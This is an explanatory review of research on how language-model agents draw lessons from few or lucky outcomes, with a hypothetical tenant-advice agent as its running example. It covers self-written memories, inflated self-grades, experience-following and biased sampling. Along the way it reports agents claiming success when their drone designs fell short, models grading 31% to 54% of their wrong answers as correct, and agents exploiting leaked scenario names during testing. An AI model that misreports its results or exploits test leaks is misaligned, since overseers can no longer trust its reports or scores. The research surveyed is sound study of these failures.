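The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a survival rate of 68.0%. The best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario, and random designs achieve 52%. When the researchers removed the bias towards survivors from the data, the agents' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference, as GPT-5.5 scored between 65.4% and 67.8% at three settings.

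The agents also had to explain their designs, and only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. Other models graded these explanations and agreed only moderately on the causal criteria. The designs show similar problems. In 74% of 504 sessions with the antenna trap, the agent tried no more than two settings for at least one part, so it learned little about what that part did. In about 10% of these sessions, the agent found a suitably weak antenna and then abandoned it. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with the antenna's protection set to 5, then submitted a design with it set to 10.

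In 39 sessions, the agent reported success even though its design clearly fell short of the target. Before seeing the result, GLM-4.7 predicted survival above 75%, but the actual figure was 50.1%.

Some of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the game. The best possible designs assume full knowledge of how the simulator works, and ten batches of 20 drones give noisy results. The comparison methods were also simple, so it is unclear how close a skilled human experimenter would come to the best possible designs.

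An accident during testing suggests that many agents could deal with a trap once they knew about it. The software leaked the internal names of the scenarios, such as one that began "deployment_zone_trap", and some agents found them. Survival averaged 18.5 points higher in the affected trials than after Chen and colleagues fixed the leak. One model reached 94%, which is above the supposed maximum, so the leak may have distorted the results in other ways. Still, an agent that sees the word "trap" in a name can infer that the obvious reading of the data is wrong, and a tenant's case file has no such label.

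## Drawing general lessons from few or lucky outcomes

Even an agent that compares helped people with unhelped people can conclude too much from its first few cases. Suppose the tenant agent tries a new kind of letter once, and the tenant clears the arrears. If the agent started with no idea how often such letters work, so that every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, it should now be 95% sure that the true rate is between 16% and 99%. (After one success in one try, the probability that the true rate is below x is x², so the range runs from √0.025 to √0.975.) More cases narrow the range slowly:

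| Results so far | 95% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 try | 16% to 99% |
| 14 in 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 140 in 200 | 63% to 76% |
| 1,400 in 2,000 | 68% to 72% |

Even after 200 letters, the range includes 65%, the share of the agent's tenants who would have recovered without help.

In practice the agent has to estimate the rate without help as well, which takes more cases still. Researchers usually plan a comparison so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

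n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without help, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 70% from 65% takes about 1,370 people per group. With 200 per group, the comparison would detect the agent's effect only about 19% of the time. Larger effects are much easier to find, and telling 75% from 65% takes about 330 people per group.

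A single case should hardly change the agent's mind. Suppose it thinks that its advice is equally likely to raise the recovery rate from 65% to 70% or to have no effect. One recovery should raise its confidence that the advice works from 50% to 52%, and one failure should lower it to 46%. Even ten recoveries in a row should raise it only to 68%.

### How people judge small samples and lucky results

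People expect results from small samples to repeat more reliably than they do. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1982, first published in 1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked research psychologists about an experiment on 20 people that had just reached statistical significance (z = 2.23). The psychologists estimated the chance that another 10 people, analyzed separately, would give a significant result on a one-tailed test. Their median answer was 85%, but the chance would be about 47% if the true effect were exactly as large as the first experiment suggested.

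The "law of small numbers" is the mistaken belief that a small sample will closely resemble the population it comes from. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who hold this belief rarely attribute a surprising result to chance, because they can find a causal explanation for it, so they get few opportunities to learn how much chance matters. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports experiments with money at stake in which participants expected short runs of coin flips to be more evenly balanced than they are. Participants also underestimated how close large samples come to the true average, so they trusted large samples too little.

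Outcome bias is a related error in which people judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles and their results. The students had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the choice. They still rated the decision-maker's thinking more highly when the result was good. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found the bias again.

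Outcome bias matters most for chance outcomes, which are successes or failures that reveal little about whether the decision behind them was sound. For example, the tenant agent's advice improves a tenant's chances, but 3 in 10 tenants who get it are still in arrears a month later.

### How an agent turns one result into a lesson

Many agents store a written lesson after each task, so by design they draw general conclusions from single cases. These lessons change their behaviour without retraining.

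*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential version of this. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator, which can be a simple rule or another call to a language model, scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record of it, works out which action caused the failure and writes a reflection on what the agent should have done instead. The agent then tries the same task again with this reflection in its prompt. It usually keeps only its last one to three reflections. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game. Developers still use the design, for instance in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), where the memory also holds at most three entries.

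Blaming a particular action after one failure is often reasonable in such a game. If the spatula wasn't in the first drawer, it won't be there on the next attempt either. A wrong lesson also does limited damage, because the agent retries the same task and soon finds that it didn't help.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies lessons to new tasks as well. After each task, the same model that did the work judges whether it succeeded. It then writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short piece of advice. It has to explain why a successful attempt worked, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past task and adds its items to the agent's prompt. The system never removes old items, so mistakes can accumulate.

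On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, this memory raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, and two other models also improved, so lessons from single attempts can be useful. The model judged its own shopping tasks correctly only 72.7% of the time, but the agent's performance changed little when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time.

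More accurate verdicts would not solve the problem of luck, because a sound decision can fail by chance. "Failure" is then the correct verdict, but the model still has to explain what went wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues also had the model make five attempts at each task and compare them before writing a lesson. On the shopping tasks, the best of the five attempts succeeded 55.1% of the time, against 52.4% when the model wrote lessons from each attempt separately. The gain is modest, but comparing attempts gives the model some chance to notice that the same approach can both succeed and fail. The tenant agent can't make this comparison because it gets only one attempt per tenant.

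### A lesson written after bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether lessons drawn from few or lucky outcomes let chance affect later decisions. The study used 256 invented situations, each with a routine job, such as exporting sales records, and two interchangeable tools for doing it. A log showed how each tool had performed over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In one example, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it should make almost no difference to the choice.

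For each situation, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and assigned the result, either a success or a temporary error, regardless of the quality of the choice. A model read the record and wrote a lesson, using the instructions from ReasoningBank's published code with two small changes. A new session of the same model then saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run. Nakayashiki published the plan in advance and collected 90,084 answers from 11 models.

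| Previous run | Saved note | Chose the worse tool next |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | Lesson from that failure | 11.6% |
| Better tool failed | Lesson from a success with the same tool | 0.4% |
| Better tool failed | Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | Lesson from a failure of the same tool | 0.2% |
| Worse tool succeeded | Lesson from that success | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | Irrelevant fact | 0.3% |

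The models almost always chose correctly when they knew about the failure but had an irrelevant note. They also chose correctly when they had the lesson from a failure but had just seen the tool succeed. Together, a failure and a lesson about it made them switch to the worse tool in about one case in nine, even though the lesson added no information about either tool. Nakayashiki did not test a note that only restated the failure, so some of the effect may come from reading about it twice.

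Some lessons were reasonable, but the model later applied them in the wrong place. After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run. In the next session, the model took this as a reason to start the following run with the worse tool. Grok 4.7 wrote a more sweeping lesson after one failed software build: "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check." By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after one failure that the choice had been sound and that about one run in eight would fail anyway.

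Checking whether a lesson recommends the worse tool by name would have been a poor safeguard. None of Grok's lessons from these failures named the worse tool, yet they misled Grok in 10.5% of cases. Two thirds of Opus's lessons named it, but they never misled Opus.

Nakayashiki also tried a note that ordered the model, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool on every run. Kimi K3 never obeyed the order and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in 4 of 1,024 cases, but both followed misleading lessons more than 10% of the time. A developer who tested these two models only with planted orders would have concluded that their memory was safe.

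### When switching after one failure makes sense

A failure can mean that something has broken. In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so switching was clearly a mistake. The lesson's effect in those situations was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, the log contained only the success counts, and the effect was 18.1 points. Most of the 11.6% therefore comes from cases where a cautious agent might reasonably have wondered whether the better tool was still working.

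One error is sometimes enough evidence to change course. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a game whose rules switch without warning. Once people and models had worked out the game's structure, their accuracy fell to almost zero at a switch, then rose on the next try to over 90% for people and about 80% for models.

This doesn't fully excuse the switching in Nakayashiki's study. When the models read an irrelevant note, they stayed with the better tool more than 99% of the time after a failure, even when the log didn't mention independence. They evidently didn't treat one error as a good reason to switch until they read their own lesson about it.

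The tenant agent usually isn't told whether outcomes are independent. If a landlord rejects a repayment plan, the cause may be that landlord's bad mood or the start of a new company policy. The agent should check before it writes a general rule, either by asking the landlord for a reason or by trying a few more plans.

### Rewording the instruction

Nakayashiki tested two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the rate of wrong choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single instruction that let the model write that nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%.

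The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance:

| Model | Irrelevant note | Original instructions | With the three added sentences | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
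| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |

Results varied more between models than between instructions. Three models never made the mistake, while neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Each model read only its own lessons, so it is unclear whether the worst performers wrote bad lessons or read acceptable ones badly.

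The single instruction looks like the better fix, but it differs from the original in two ways, and the study can't show which one helped. More importantly, none of the study's failures signaled a real fault. A model that can easily write "nothing needs to change" might also ignore a broken tool, and that habit would make an agent do worse in a changing world.

The set-up is also simpler than an agent's normal work. Each model read one lesson once and had to pick one of two tools. It also had an accurate log of hundreds of results, which made the lesson unnecessary. Few agents have such a log, and an agent that had to rely on its lessons alone might do worse, though Nakayashiki didn't test this. Still, the result suggests storing counts with any lesson, because the models made very few mistakes when they had the counts and no misleading advice.

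### Learning more from wins than from losses

In Nakayashiki's study, almost all the harm came from bad luck rather than good luck. An earlier set of experiments found nearly the reverse. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3, a 2023 model, play slot machines in four imaginary casinos, visiting each one 24 times. Each casino had two machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing, and the prompt listed all the earlier results.

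The researchers then fitted a version of the Rescorla–Wagner model to its choices. This is the same simple learning algorithm that overrates useless drugs at first, but with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. If V is the expected payout of a machine and r is what it just paid, then

new V = V + α⁺(r − V) if the result was better than expected,

new V = V + α⁻(r − V) if it was worse.

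A learning rate of 0 means that a result changes nothing, and a rate of 1 means that the latest result replaces everything before it. The best fit was α⁺ = 0.87 for wins and α⁻ = 0.10 for losses. At these rates, a machine's estimated payout rises from 25 cents to about 47 cents after one win but falls only to 22.5 cents after one loss. After that win, it would take six losses in a row to bring the estimate back below 25 cents. People show the same asymmetry in this task, but less strongly.

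Two further experiments examined when the asymmetry occurs. In one, the model also saw what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid. It learned more from bad surprises than good ones about that machine, so for both machines it gave more weight to results that supported its choice. In the other experiment, some of the listed results came from visits when "someone else played". The learning rates for the model's own choices were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's choices, a single rate for both fitted best, so the asymmetry disappeared when the prompt didn't present the choice as the model's own.

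This asymmetry may be a sensible way to play, even though it resembles self-serving bias. Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch to win as much as possible in games like these. Such training tends to produce nearly optimal players, and the networks outperformed both Claude and people. The networks showed the same asymmetry, and it also disappeared for other players' choices.

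One explanation is that a player needs to choose the better machine, which doesn't require knowing exactly how good it is. Someone who has found the better machine will still lose on it quite often, and discounting those losses prevents needless switching. The cost is an inflated estimate. Under the formula above, an option that succeeds with probability p settles on average at

pα⁺ / [pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻].

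With Claude's rates of 0.87 and 0.10, an agent's estimate would settle at about 95% for an approach that works 70% of the time, and at about 94% for one that works 65% of the time. The agent would still rank them correctly on average, but it would believe that both rarely fail. That may be harmless at a slot machine, but it would be a serious error for an agent that reports its success rate to a housing charity or decides when to call in a human caseworker.

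The defence also applies only to tasks like those the networks trained on. Schubert and colleagues leave open whether language models keep the asymmetry where it does harm. They point out that they inferred the learning rates from choices, so some other process could have produced the same behaviour.

### Newer models show other patterns

Later studies have not found one consistent way that models learn from results. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times, and after each choice showed them what both options had paid. The models chose whichever option had paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and prompt format, compared with 67% for people.

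In one game, a risky option gave 1 point 90% of the time and took away 10 points the other 10%, for an average loss of 0.1 points, while the safe option always gave 0. After a 10-point loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round, then largely went back to it. Including the full history of results in every prompt didn't prevent this. These models reacted strongly to both good and bad results, which doesn't fit Claude 1.3's pattern. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) also found that models overreact to recent demand when they decide how much stock to order.

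In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose 100 times between two options with the same 25% chance of winning. At the least random setting, the model picked one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. The models usually started with the first option listed, and an early win was often enough to keep them there. After a loss, they switched only 3% to 9% of the time. Wang and colleagues fitted one learning rate for all results, so they couldn't tell whether the models gave wins more weight than losses.

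The games differ in what the models could see, which may explain some of the disagreement. A company's models can also change between versions. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested how 16 models judge the probability of good and bad events, and 14 were too optimistic. The only pessimistic ones were Anthropic's frontier models. Judging probabilities is a different skill from learning from results, but this finding is a reason not to assume that current Claude models share the optimism of Claude 1.3.

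### Why good luck misled one agent and bad luck another

The results from Claude 1.3 and from *Lessons from Luck* are compatible because the models had different amounts of evidence. Claude 1.3 had only a short list of results to learn from, so a single win could change its estimate a great deal. Nakayashiki's models had hundreds of recorded runs showing which tool was better, so it is unsurprising that a lucky success with the worse tool rarely outweighed that record.

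The failures changed the models' behaviour because of the writing step, in which an instruction required them to explain the failure and propose a way to prevent it. When the models had only the result and an irrelevant note, they almost ignored the failure, much as Claude 1.3 gave little weight to its losses. Nakayashiki suggests that the instruction prompts a change of action because it implies that something was wrong with the run. The improvement from the single instruction fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

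The prompts also differed in who made the choice. Claude 1.3 read that "you" had played a machine, while Nakayashiki's prompt mentioned only that a tool "was used" in the previous run. Nakayashiki's wording is closer to the experiment with another player, where Claude 1.3 treated good and bad surprises alike.

One agent could therefore make both errors. While working through a list of tenants, it may give too little weight to cases where its favourite approach fails. When it writes a lesson at the end of the session about one tenant who lost their home, it may blame a sound approach and stop using it, and so get no further results that could correct the lesson. Nobody seems to have tested the same model for both errors.

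## How self-graded successes are stored and reused

In Nakayashiki's experiment, each model read one lesson once, whereas a working agent keeps adding to a store of hundreds of records. Often no independent check is available to show which past tasks went well, so the agent relies on its self-grade, the score it gives its own finished task.

Suppose the tenant agent keeps a memory of this kind:

1. It finishes a task. A tenant wants to contest a late fee, and the agent drafts a letter citing a rule that doesn't apply to that type of tenancy.
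2. It grades the task. The letter reads well, so the agent gives itself 1 out of 1.
3. It stores the request, the letter and the grade.
4. Another tenant asks about a late fee, and the agent retrieves the old case because the two requests look alike.
5. It writes a similar letter with the same wrong rule, partly because the high grade marks the old letter as a good example.
6. It gives the new letter a 1 and stores that too.

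The memory now holds two cases that seem to confirm each other, although neither contains any evidence that the rule applies.

### How inflated grades spread

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, define self-grade bias as

b = r − U,

where r is the agent's grade and U is the true value of the work. If U is 1 for correct work and 0 for wrong work, the letter above has a bias of 1. When the researchers had models answer factual questions and grade themselves, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. (These figures don't rank the models, because the researchers did not establish the true answers in the same way for all three.)

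The researchers call it an Echo Gap when an agent overrates wrong memories and the ones it overrates most also have the most influence on later work. A memory's influence is the probability that the agent retrieves it, multiplied by how much the agent trusts it once retrieved. Inflated grades can raise either factor.

Retrieval comes first. Some agents favour memories with high grades. Suppose the probability of retrieving a memory with grade Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), where the "temperature" T sets how picky the agent is, with a low T meaning that it takes almost nothing but the top grades. With honest grades, wrong memories have Q = 0 and right ones Q = 1. If the agent instead gives its wrong memories a grade of b, their share of all retrievals grows by a factor of

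A = e^(b/T) × [W + R·e^(1/T)] / [W·e^(b/T) + R·e^(1/T)],

where W and R are the numbers of wrong and right memories.

Suppose an agent has 20 wrong memories and 80 right ones, with b = 0.8 and T = 0.5. With honest grades, each wrong memory has a weight of 1 and each right one a weight of e² ≈ 7.39, so wrong memories make up 20/611 of retrievals, or 3.3%. Inflation raises the weight of each wrong memory to e^(b/T) = e^1.6 ≈ 4.95, which increases their share about 4.4 times, to 99/690, or 14.4%. The share can't grow by more than a factor of e^(b/T), and it comes close to that limit only when wrong memories are rare.

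A larger factor can come with a smaller share of wrong memories. Halving T to 0.25 raises the factor to about 22 but lowers the share to 10%. A lower T makes the agent more selective, so with accurate grades it would rarely use the wrong memories, and even a large increase from that level leaves their share small.

Many agents ignore grades when they search and take the most similar cases, which makes A equal to 1. Inflated grades can still give wrong memories more influence if the agent sees the grade beside each case and relies more on those marked as successes. If τ(Q) is the weight it gives to a case with grade Q, that influence grows by a factor of τ(b)/τ(0). For example, an agent that relies twice as heavily on cases marked as successes as on those marked as failures doubles the influence of every wrong case it has approved. When grades affect both which cases the agent retrieves and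 how much it relies on them, the two factors multiply.

### Why a stronger grader may not help

Having a better model grade the memories again helps little if that model makes the same mistakes. If the tenant agent learned its wrong rule from a common misunderstanding online, a larger model may well have learned it too, and its approval would not be evidence that the rule is correct.

A useful check therefore needs verdicts that track the truth and errors that are independent of the agent's own. Asadolahi and colleagues tested several checks on Claude Haiku 4.5's memories. The last column of the table shows how much each check improved the correlation between stored grades and the truth, which started at 0.22:

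| Check | Correlation of verdicts with truth | Correlation of errors with the agent's bias | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model answers again | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Looking up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

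Averaging the three judges didn't help, because a panel cancels out only the errors its members don't share.

The contrast in the table is probably sharper than it would be in other settings, partly because a check that can look up facts is almost as good as an answer key for factual questions. The questions were also very hard, and only 15 of the 144 memories that the agent had marked as correct were actually correct. Some of the overlap in errors also arises because both errors are calculated by subtracting the same true value.

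The argument for independence doesn't depend on these numbers. Let β be the extent to which the checker's error rises with the agent's bias (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the checker repeats the bias in full), and let k be the variance of the checker's remaining error divided by the variance of the bias. If the agent moves each stored grade part of the way towards the checker's verdict, then at best it removes a share of

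(1 − β)² / [(1 − β)² + k]

of the variance in its bias. With k = 0.25, that is 80% when β = 0, 50% when β = 0.5, 4% when β = 0.9 and nothing when β = 1. A fairly noisy checker can be valuable if its noise has nothing to do with the agent's mistakes.

Using a more capable model doesn't guarantee safety either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, simulated agents that write conclusions into a store and later read them back. With frontier models, the agents' own errors captured the store in 85% of runs, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulation makes copying more likely than real questions do, so 85% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

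### Correcting grades without an answer key

Asadolahi and colleagues then tested a complete agent on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that each require a database query. For each question, the agent retrieves the four most similar past cases, along with their grades. It then plans, writes a query, grades it and stores the result. Retrieval depends only on similarity, so inflated grades can do harm only by making the agent trust the retrieved cases too much.

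The LUCID correction lowers a stored grade from 1 to 0 when it finds any of three warning signs. The first is that the query crashes, times out or gives different results when run twice. The second is that it returns nothing when the question should have an answer. The third is that it filters on a name or value that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old case. LUCID can check for all three without the right answer or another call to a model.

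| Agent | First task order | Second task order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The self-graded memory helped on average, by 1.6 points or about 25 questions, even though 42% of the cases marked as correct were wrong. LUCID added another 2.9 points. The range for its advantage excluded zero in both task orders, though only barely in the first (0.2 to 3.6 points), and only two orders were tested.

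LUCID missed most of the wrong memories, but 90% of the memories it flagged were wrong. For a correction like this, accurate flags matter more than complete coverage. If demoting a good memory hurts as much as demoting a bad one helps, the correction has a net benefit when more than half of its flags are right.

The researchers also modelled how errors build up. When none of the retrieved cases was a wrong one marked as correct, the agent got 32% of questions wrong. On their fitted line, this error rate rises by 3.8 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of retrieved cases that are wrong but marked as correct. The agent approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its correct ones. Starting from a clean memory, 100 questions would give 32 wrong queries, of which it would approve about 24, and 68 correct ones, of which it would approve about 61. So 28% of the approved cases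 would be wrong. These would raise the error rate in the next round. If each round's cases replaced the previous round's, the share of wrong cases would climb to 39%, then 43%, and level off at 45%. It would level off well below 100% because wrong examples cause errors in only some of the later queries.

The predicted 45% is close to the actual 42%, but this is a weak test because the model's inputs come from the same run. Question difficulty is also a confounder, because a question that resembles ones the agent got wrong is likely to be hard for it anyway. Splitting the questions into three difficulty bands removed only part of this problem. The comparison with LUCID is better evidence, because the stored grades changed while the questions and their order stayed the same.

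### Where self-grades have worked better

Ouyang and colleagues report larger gains from ReasoningBank, which also relies on the model's own verdicts. Besides the improvement for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate on WebArena's website tasks rose from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

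ReasoningBank tolerated inaccurate judges when tested with simulated ones that made their errors at random. Such a judge will sometimes reject the letter with the wrong rule, but a judge that shares the agent's belief in the rule will approve it every time. The worry about inflated grades therefore remains, because the test did not measure how well ReasoningBank tolerates errors that match the agent's.

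Stored errors matter because agents copy what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembles a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the old output, which they call experience-following. They ran three agents on GPT-4o-mini, each starting with 100 or 180 examples, and varied what the agents could add:

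| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital-record queries | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matches the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything worked less well than keeping only the original examples. Storing only what a model approved nearly doubled the hospital agent's success rate, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples. A poor grader can also hurt performance when it decides what to delete. Deleting memories that had apparently led to bad results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged those results, but raised it from 63.3% to 67.7% when they were checked against known answers.

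### Correct grades and bad memories

Accurate grades don't guarantee useful memories. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested ReasoningBank with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and gave it the benchmark's verdict on every task. ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena in the usual task order, but that could be chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, it did 4.5 points worse than the same agent without memory.

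The usual task order happens to run from easy to hard. The agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after the first 150, so in this order a learning agent starts by storing mostly successes. Real users' requests don't arrive in order of difficulty. Memory also made results less repeatable. Across ReasoningBank and an older method, results varied more between identical runs with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons.

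When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated travel distances with the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance over the Earth's surface. This occasionally produced an accepted answer, so the agent saved this method as a lesson and used it more and more. In another task, a user with jaw clenching asked for something that could help. The expected answer was a mouth guard from the shop, but the agent advised seeing a dentist. From this "failure" it learned to gather patient details before giving medical guidance. Ye and colleagues conclude that without validation such memories are "merely unverified hypotheses". Giving the lesson-writer the scoring rules, error messages and clearer instructions recovered 2.9 points in one shuffled order, though the agent still did worse than without memory.

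A lesson can even be about the wrong task. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs of a Reflexion agent on household tasks and found 16 tasks in which the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of the 121 reflections named the right object. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. After the researchers wiped its memory, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt. With memory, those two had taken seven and eight attempts. The agent failed the other 14 within ten attempts even without memory, so bad reflections were not the main obstacle in those tasks. The logs come from an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini always named the right object. Replacing the agent's own diagnosis with a program's list of failed actions raised correct mentions of the object to 86%.

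Storing conclusions at all may be part of the problem. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared agents that keep raw records of their actions with agents that keep the rules they inferred. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, the success rate was about 41% without memory, 49% with stored rules and 53% with raw records. It was highest, at 60%, when the agent kept raw records, wrote new guidance for each task where that seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards. But raw records can preserve old mistakes too. If a faulty rule shaped an earlier run, the record of that run remains after the rule is deleted, and the agent may infer the same rule from it again.

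An agent's instructions can also retain changes that succeeded only by luck. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly revise the prompts, tools and rules of another agent that controlled a simulated robot. Success was measured by the simulator. With five runs per round, a single lucky run changes the score by 20 percentage points. Even with 100 runs per round, when every revision was accepted, the success rate rose from 42% to 47% and then fell to 34% within eight rounds, because each new revision built on the bad ones before it.

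The researchers then accepted a revision only if it beat the current version on the same cases. After 30 rounds of 100 runs each, success on new tasks had risen from 51% to 67%. With five runs per round, the same rule left success at 47%, slightly below the starting rate, so the comparison also needs enough cases.

### From database queries to tenants

Experience-following probably also occurs in agents that help people, because it concerns how models use examples and appeared in three very different jobs. The sizes of the gains and losses will probably differ for these agents, since they varied so much between agents and task orders.

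LUCID's warning signs have rough counterparts in the tenant agent's work, such as a letter that bounces, a form that the relief office rejects, or a reference to a scheme that closed last year. These signs are easy to check and would reveal botched work, and their errors are mostly unrelated to what the agent believes. They would not flag a well-written repayment plan for someone who was about to catch up anyway.

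When an agent writes a correct database query, it has made a difference, because nobody else was going to write the query. When it advises tenants, a good result may not be due to the advice. Suppose the agent stores the result from each tenant's rent ledger instead of grading itself. The ledger is accurate, and any errors in it are independent of the agent's. The agent would record 140 successes among the 200 tenants, for an average grade of 0.70. But if the true value U is the effect of the advice, its average is 0.05, so the grades are too high by 0.65 on average even if every ledger entry is correct. To rank memories by measured benefit, the agent would need records of similar tenants who didn't receive the advice.

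## Why a poor strategy can keep confirming itself

When an agent that advises tenants copies every outcome from an accurate rent ledger, its own choices still determine which outcomes it can copy. If it stops offering one kind of help, it gets no new results for that kind. If it advises every tenant, it gets no results for tenants without advice. Either gap can keep the agent from correcting a mistaken belief, even though every record is correct.

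### Good options that never get a second chance

Suppose the tenant agent tries phoning landlords, and 70% of tenants clear their arrears when it does. It phones for three tenants and gives the method up if at most one of them recovers. The chance of this is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 21.6%.

Of 1,000 agents with this rule, about 216 would abandon a good method after an unlucky start. They would not discover the mistake, because they would never phone again. The other 784 would keep phoning and learn the true rate. Averaged over all 1,000 agents, the estimated success rate would be 61%, about nine points too low.

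Good luck does less lasting damage. A method that works only 40% of the time would pass the same test in 35% of cases, but the agent would then use it with dozens more tenants, and its observed success rate would fall towards 40%. If the agent has a better method to compare it with, it can switch.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They show that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky or new ones. A company can therefore seem afraid of risk even if it doesn't dislike risk.

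The effect doesn't require the agent to drop an option completely. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends it to learners that merely use a disliked option less. Suppose the agent phones nine more landlords if the first call succeeds, but only one more if it fails. Its average estimate is then

0.7 × (1 + 9 × 0.7)/10 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.7)/2 = 61.6%,

which is again well below 70%, because an early failure has so few later results to dilute it.

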